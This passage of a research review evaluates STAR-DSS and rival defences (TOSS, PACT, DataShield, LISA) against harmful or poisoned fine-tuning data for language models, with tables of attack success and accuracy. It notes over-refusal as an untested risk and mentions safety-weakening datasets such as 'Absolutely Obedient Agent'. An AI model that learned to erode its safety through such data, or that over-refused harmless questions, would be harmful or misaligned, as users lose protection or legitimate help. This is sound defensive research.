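Peng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that STAR-DSS does worse with a less accurate guard model. Llama Guard-3-8B gave the best results of the four guard models they tried on PureBad, 75.45 on HEx-PHI and 90.19 on AdvBench, although it misses 18% of the harmful examples. Granite Guardian-3.1-8B, which misses 3%, gave 72.12 and 85.58.

The miss rate may be the wrong measure. It counts verdicts on complete responses, but a guard model that wrongly passes a whole response may still have given most of its chunks low scores. The scores with Llama Guard-3-8B are also identical to the original model's on both lists, as we would expect if fine-tuning had hardly changed the model.

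The paper's comparison of how well filtering and STAR-DSS tolerate a weaker guard model is also flawed, because it uses a different replacement guard for each. Filtering's score on AdvBench fell by 22.88 points when Llama Guard-3-8B replaced Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, which raised the miss rate from 3% to 18%. STAR-DSS's score fell by only 3.84 points, but its replacement guard was Granite Guardian-3.1-8B, whose miss rate is also 3%. The correct comparison uses Llama Guard-3-8B for both methods and is more favourable to STAR-DSS, which scored 90.19 to filtering's 56.35, a lead of 33.84 points.

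### Gaps in the design

Another series of experiments varies the harmful share of the training data from 0% to 100%. The HEx-PHI score stays between 92 and 94 up to 80%, then falls to 72.12 at 100%. Every mixture below 100% also contains trusted safe data, so the stable scores don't show that the method itself copes with almost any amount of harmful data. The fall at 100% could come from the extra harmful data or from the loss of the safe data, and the results don't show which. The 80% score matches the one for PureBad with safe data to two decimal places, so it is probably the same run.

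The paper gives one safety score per setting, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. In the NeurIPS checklist, Peng and colleagues said they report error bars or other information about statistical significance, on the grounds that they show generalisation across diverse settings. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how much a single score would change if they trained the model again. This is a problem for leads of two or three points, but not for leads of 30 or 40. Peng and colleagues have published their code, so other groups can run the repeats.

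The authors also report no run on harmless customer data alone. Most uploads to a real service are presumably harmless, so a provider would want to know whether STAR-DSS protects refusals during such training. It may not, because its loss on harmless text is almost the same as that of SFT. A guard model that wrongly gave low scores to legitimate medical or security data would also keep the fine-tuned model from learning that data, and GSM8K is too innocuous to show this.

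Finally, none of the tests measures over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. MMLU, ARC-C and GSM8K would detect such a model, but not one that had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, as some of Bianchi and colleagues' models did. This matters most where a model scored as safer after fine-tuning with STAR-DSS than before, because over-refusal would produce the same scores.

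## What later studies by other groups show

At least two other groups have tested STAR-DSS, each as a baseline for its own defence. It made models safer in nearly every test, but sometimes made them considerably less accurate. Neither group compared it with guard filtering, the method that performed closest to it in the original experiments. Other studies bear on the ideas behind STAR-DSS, which are to treat safe and unsafe parts of a response differently, keep the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, and rely on a guard model to detect harm.

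### Independent tests of STAR-DSS

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) updated all of each model's weights for five passes over the data, while *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA for twenty passes. Both studies mixed harmful examples into the training data for a legitimate task, usually with 1,000 examples in total. Besides GSM8K, they used SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of a sentence) and AG News (classifying the topic of a news item). The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags, so lower is better. The two groups used different classifiers, so scores are comparable only within each study. The table gives results with 10% harmful data.

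| Study | Model and task | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, STAR-DSS | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 27.6 | 16.8 | 64.7 | 57.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 34.2 | 18.9 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, AG News | 31.0 | 16.9 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 27.3 | 10.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
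| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 27.3 | 20.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 12.3 | 1.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 14.3 | 1.6 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
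| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 49.4 | 7.4 | 95.2 | 60.8 |

STAR-DSS lowered the harmful score in every row. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, the harmful score with STAR-DSS stayed flat as the share of harmful data rose from 0% to 20%, while the score with SFT rose from 1.6 to 20.9. These results support the original paper's main finding, using models about eight times the size of the one in its main comparison.

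The accuracy figures are harder to explain. In five of the eleven rows, accuracy fell by more than five points, and on Mistral it dropped to 61% on a task where guessing would give about 50%. The two studies' results also differ on where accuracy falls. With Llama-3-8B on SST-2, Liu and colleagues found no loss, while Zhang and colleagues found a loss of five points.

Accuracy fell even when the training data contained nothing harmful, from 67.2% to 59.8% on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' test and from 92.4% to 84.8% on SST-2 in Zhang and colleagues'. The drop should be very small, because the STAR-DSS loss is almost the same as the SFT loss on text that scores near 1. Either the guard model gave harmless answers low scores, or the groups set up the method differently from the original. Checking the STAR scores of the clean training data would show which explanation is right.

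Against other defences, STAR-DSS did less well than in the original paper. Averaged over five harmful shares on Llama-3-8B and GSM8K, its harmful score was 16.9 and its accuracy 60.0%. LISA did better on both counts, with 13.9 and 69.1%. Deep Token was about as safe as STAR-DSS, at 17.8, and far more accurate, at 69.1%. On SST-2 and AG News, however, STAR-DSS beat Deep Token by 10 and 12 points on the harmful score and by 5 to 7 points on accuracy. (Tiansheng Huang, the first author of LISA, also co-wrote *Surgery*.)

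Zhang and colleagues found STAR-DSS and LISA about equally safe on Llama-3.1-8B and SST-2, but STAR-DSS's accuracy averaged 85.5% and LISA's 74.2%. The best earlier defence in that comparison was the Bayesian Data Scheduler from *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), which also scores the customer's data. The scheduler had a harmful score of 1.7, against 1.5 for STAR-DSS, and an accuracy of 91.8%, close to SFT's.

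Each group's own defence outperformed STAR-DSS. This is expected in papers that introduce a new defence, because researchers tune their own method for the tests they run and usually use a rival's existing settings. Small gaps also mean little, because scores vary between training runs. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained each model three times in a similar set-up without STAR-DSS, and the standard deviation of the harmful score was often between 1 and 5 points.

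Liu and colleagues also found that, on four A100 GPUs, STAR-DSS took 0.27 hours and used 122 GB of memory, compared with 0.19 hours and 97 GB for SFT.

### Working within a response

The strongest evidence for dropping parts of responses rather than whole examples comes from TOSS, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. Instead of a guard model, TOSS uses two fine-tuned copies of the original model. One is trained on harmful conversations until its safety degrades, and the other is trained on ordinary task data. A token's score is its loss under the task-trained copy minus its loss under the degraded copy. If the task-trained copy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the degraded copy gives it 0.5, the losses are 4.6 and 0.7 and the score is 3.9. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and removes the top 10% from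 the loss. The removed tokens still serve as context, but the model is not trained to produce them, and no KL term keeps its predictions at those positions close to the original model's.

Li and colleagues tested TOSS on 90,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained by SFT on the same data, so SFT scores 50% by definition. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TOSS won 87.5% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI and SEAL won 68.8%. On ordinary instructions, TOSS won 68.4% and SEAL 57.4%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both methods won less often, but TOSS still led SEAL, by 20 percentage points on HEx-PHI and 5 on ordinary instructions.

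The budget put SEAL at a disadvantage. SEAL could drop only 10% of the examples when about 20% were harmful, so it had to keep roughly half of the harmful ones. TOSS could drop 10% of the tokens, which would cover a larger share of the harmful text if harmful answers are shorter than average. However, Li and colleagues found that TOSS kept its lead at other discarding ratios.

In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues kept the TOSS scores but removed whole examples instead of individual tokens. They averaged the token scores over each example and dropped the top-ranked examples, which gave substantially worse results. But averaging is a weak way to judge an example because it hides a short harmful passage in a long answer. Ranking examples by their worst passage would have been a stronger baseline.

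A model can win most comparisons against SFT and still be unsafe. In one test, Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the degraded copy's training and then put them in the customer's data. The model trained with TOSS won 90.8% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI but still gave harmful answers to 53% of the prompts, compared with 88% after SFT.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached a different result about granularity. They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with no deliberately harmful content, after removing the riskiest 20% of either whole examples or short segments. They computed the risk scores from the internal representations of three other models. The average attack success rate was 15.1% after removing whole examples and 14.9% after removing segments. The models were slightly more useful when whole examples were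 removed.

TOSS did badly in tests by Wu and colleagues. Its average attack success rate was 43.8%, against 23.7% for SOT, a defence that weights whole examples, and on some models it did worse than SFT. They chose the tokens with one model and trained another, whose tokenizer splits words differently, and this probably explains much of the poor result. When both methods used the target model on Dolly, the averages were about 25% for TOSS and 20% for SOT.

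These results are compatible with the case for STAR-DSS but narrow it. Smaller units should help most when one response mixes harmful and useful text, as in the bank example. Alpaca and Dolly contain few such responses. For ordinary uploads, the quality of the risk score seems to matter more than the size of the unit.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Wu and colleagues also found a drawback to scoring a response by everything up to the current point, as STAR-DSS does. In one of their examples, the risk score jumped at the word "bomb" and stayed high through the harmless words that followed. They therefore scored each token by half the change in risk since the previous token, and gave each segment the highest score of any token in it. This reduced attack success from 14.1% to 9.4% on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, and from 11.9% to 7.7% on HEx-PHI.

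The same change might not help STAR-DSS. Wu and colleagues had a fixed budget, so every harmless segment they masked left a riskier one in the training data. STAR-DSS has no such budget, so if harm early in a response lowered the scores of a harmless ending, the model would learn less from the ending but would not learn more of the harm. Scoring by change could also be dangerous, because a long passage that stays equally harmful throughout would look risky only at its start. In the bank example, the guard model's score recovered when the closing refusal began, so earlier harm may affect guard models' scores less than it affects the internal signals that Wu and colleagues used.

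### The reference model as an anchor

On an unsafe chunk, STAR-DSS pulls the model towards what the reference model would write next, given the harmful text so far. That is probably a refusal at the first token of a response, but it may not be later, because even a safety-trained model tends to continue a harmful answer already under way, as Peng and colleagues' test with prefilled answers showed.

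In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this weak signal with a defence called PACT. They first looked for the tokens that a safety-trained model is much more likely than its base version to produce when answering harmful prompts. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of the top 50 during generation cut the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35%.

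PACT adds a KL term to ordinary imitation, but computes it only over these safety tokens and gives the most important ones the most weight. It also runs the reference model a second time on only the response so far, without the prompt, and blends the two predictions. The share of the prompt-free prediction depends on how uncertain the fine-tuned model is among the safety tokens. By the formula, this share stays between 27% and 73% for the early tokens and then fades.

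Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time on AG News with 10% harmful data. The three safety columns give attack success rates, in percent, on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Version | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.9 | 83.7 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| KL over the full vocabulary | 89.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| KL over safety tokens only | 88.5 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
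| With weights for importance | 89.2 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| With the prompt-free prediction | 88.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| With fading after the early tokens | 89.1 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The prompt-free prediction made by far the largest difference on HarmBench. The KL term in STAR-DSS resembles the one in the second row, which covers the full vocabulary and uses a reference model that reads both the prompt and the harmful text. But PACT keeps the full imitation loss on harmful tokens, so its KL term has to counteract that loss. STAR-DSS removes most of the loss wherever the guard model gives a low score, so the 73% can't be used to predict how STAR-DSS would do. The result matters most for harmful chunks with middling scores, where imitation is still strong. A prompt-free reference would be simple to add to STAR-DSS, but it would require another pass through the reference model.

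Choosing the right tokens may matter less than the ablation suggests. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) describes a similar penalty that keeps chosen tokens close to the original model's predictions. Llama 2 was still safer after training on Alpaca when the penalty was applied to randomly chosen tokens instead of safety-related ones. The paper also acknowledges that such a penalty largely limits the fine-tuned model to the original's safety behaviour.

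That limit can be severe. Entesari and Fazlyab gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, but a classifier then flagged its answers to 79% of harmful prompts, up from 55%. Their defence kept the model close to this poor starting point. After fine-tuning on an even mix of SST-2 and harmful data, the classifier flagged answers to 78% of the prompts, compared with 91% with SFT.

Entesari and Fazlyab also object to controlling only the average change in safety, because a few large failures may barely affect the average when safety is unchanged on most prompts. They allow the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of a set of trusted safe examples. The objection applies to STAR-DSS too, because its loss adds up the divergences of all tokens and sets no limit on any single prompt.

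### Doing without a guard model

PACT shows that a defence can work without a guard model. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful, PACT cut attack success on HarmBench from about 95% with standard supervised fine-tuning to between 13.5% and 29.5%, depending on the task. The rate before fine-tuning was 7%. Accuracy fell by at most about three points. None of these studies compared PACT with STAR-DSS directly.

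TOSS also needs no guard model, but it depends just as much on the degraded copy it uses instead. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and colleagues trained this copy on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples. TOSS's win rates against SFT on HEx-PHI were 70%, 56% and 44%, so it did worse than SFT when the copy was trained on only 500 examples. A longer version, TOSS-Pro, finds the highest-scoring examples in the customer's data, trains the degraded copy on them and scores everything again. After two rounds, it won about 74% of the comparisons whichever copy it started from.

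TOSS takes a long time to prepare. Wu and colleagues measured 675 minutes of preparation on about 14,000 Dolly examples, before fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters. For openly harmful uploads, a guard model has the practical advantage of being ready to use. It also works for any customer model, since it reads text and does not depend on how another model splits that text into tokens.

### When the training data look harmless

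STAR-DSS offers no protection when the guard model scores everything as safe. Whether this matters depends on how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect when they fine-tuned on AG News without harmful examples. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 7% to 8% after SFT, and it fell slightly on the two other sets of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data, the harmful score was 1.6 with both SFT and STAR-DSS.

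Instruction data are riskier than classification data. After SFT on Alpaca, the four models Wu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to between 24% and 62% of HEx-PHI prompts. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples lowered this to between 9% and 17%, while removing a random 20% hardly changed it, so a minority of harmless-looking examples caused most of the harmful answers. Alpaca may be riskier than AG News and SST-2 because it teaches a model to carry out whatever the user asks, whereas they teach it to output a label.

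Selecting tokens does not reliably protect against such data either. Li and colleagues built a dataset without openly harmful text, but with 400 examples in the style of the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and others already known to weaken safety. TOSS won only 55.8% of the comparisons with SFT on HEx-PHI, about the same as SEAL's 55.6%, although it did better than SEAL on a second safety test and on ordinary instructions. A provider that uses STAR-DSS would therefore still have to test each customised model for safety after training, even if every chunk of the upload scored close to 1.
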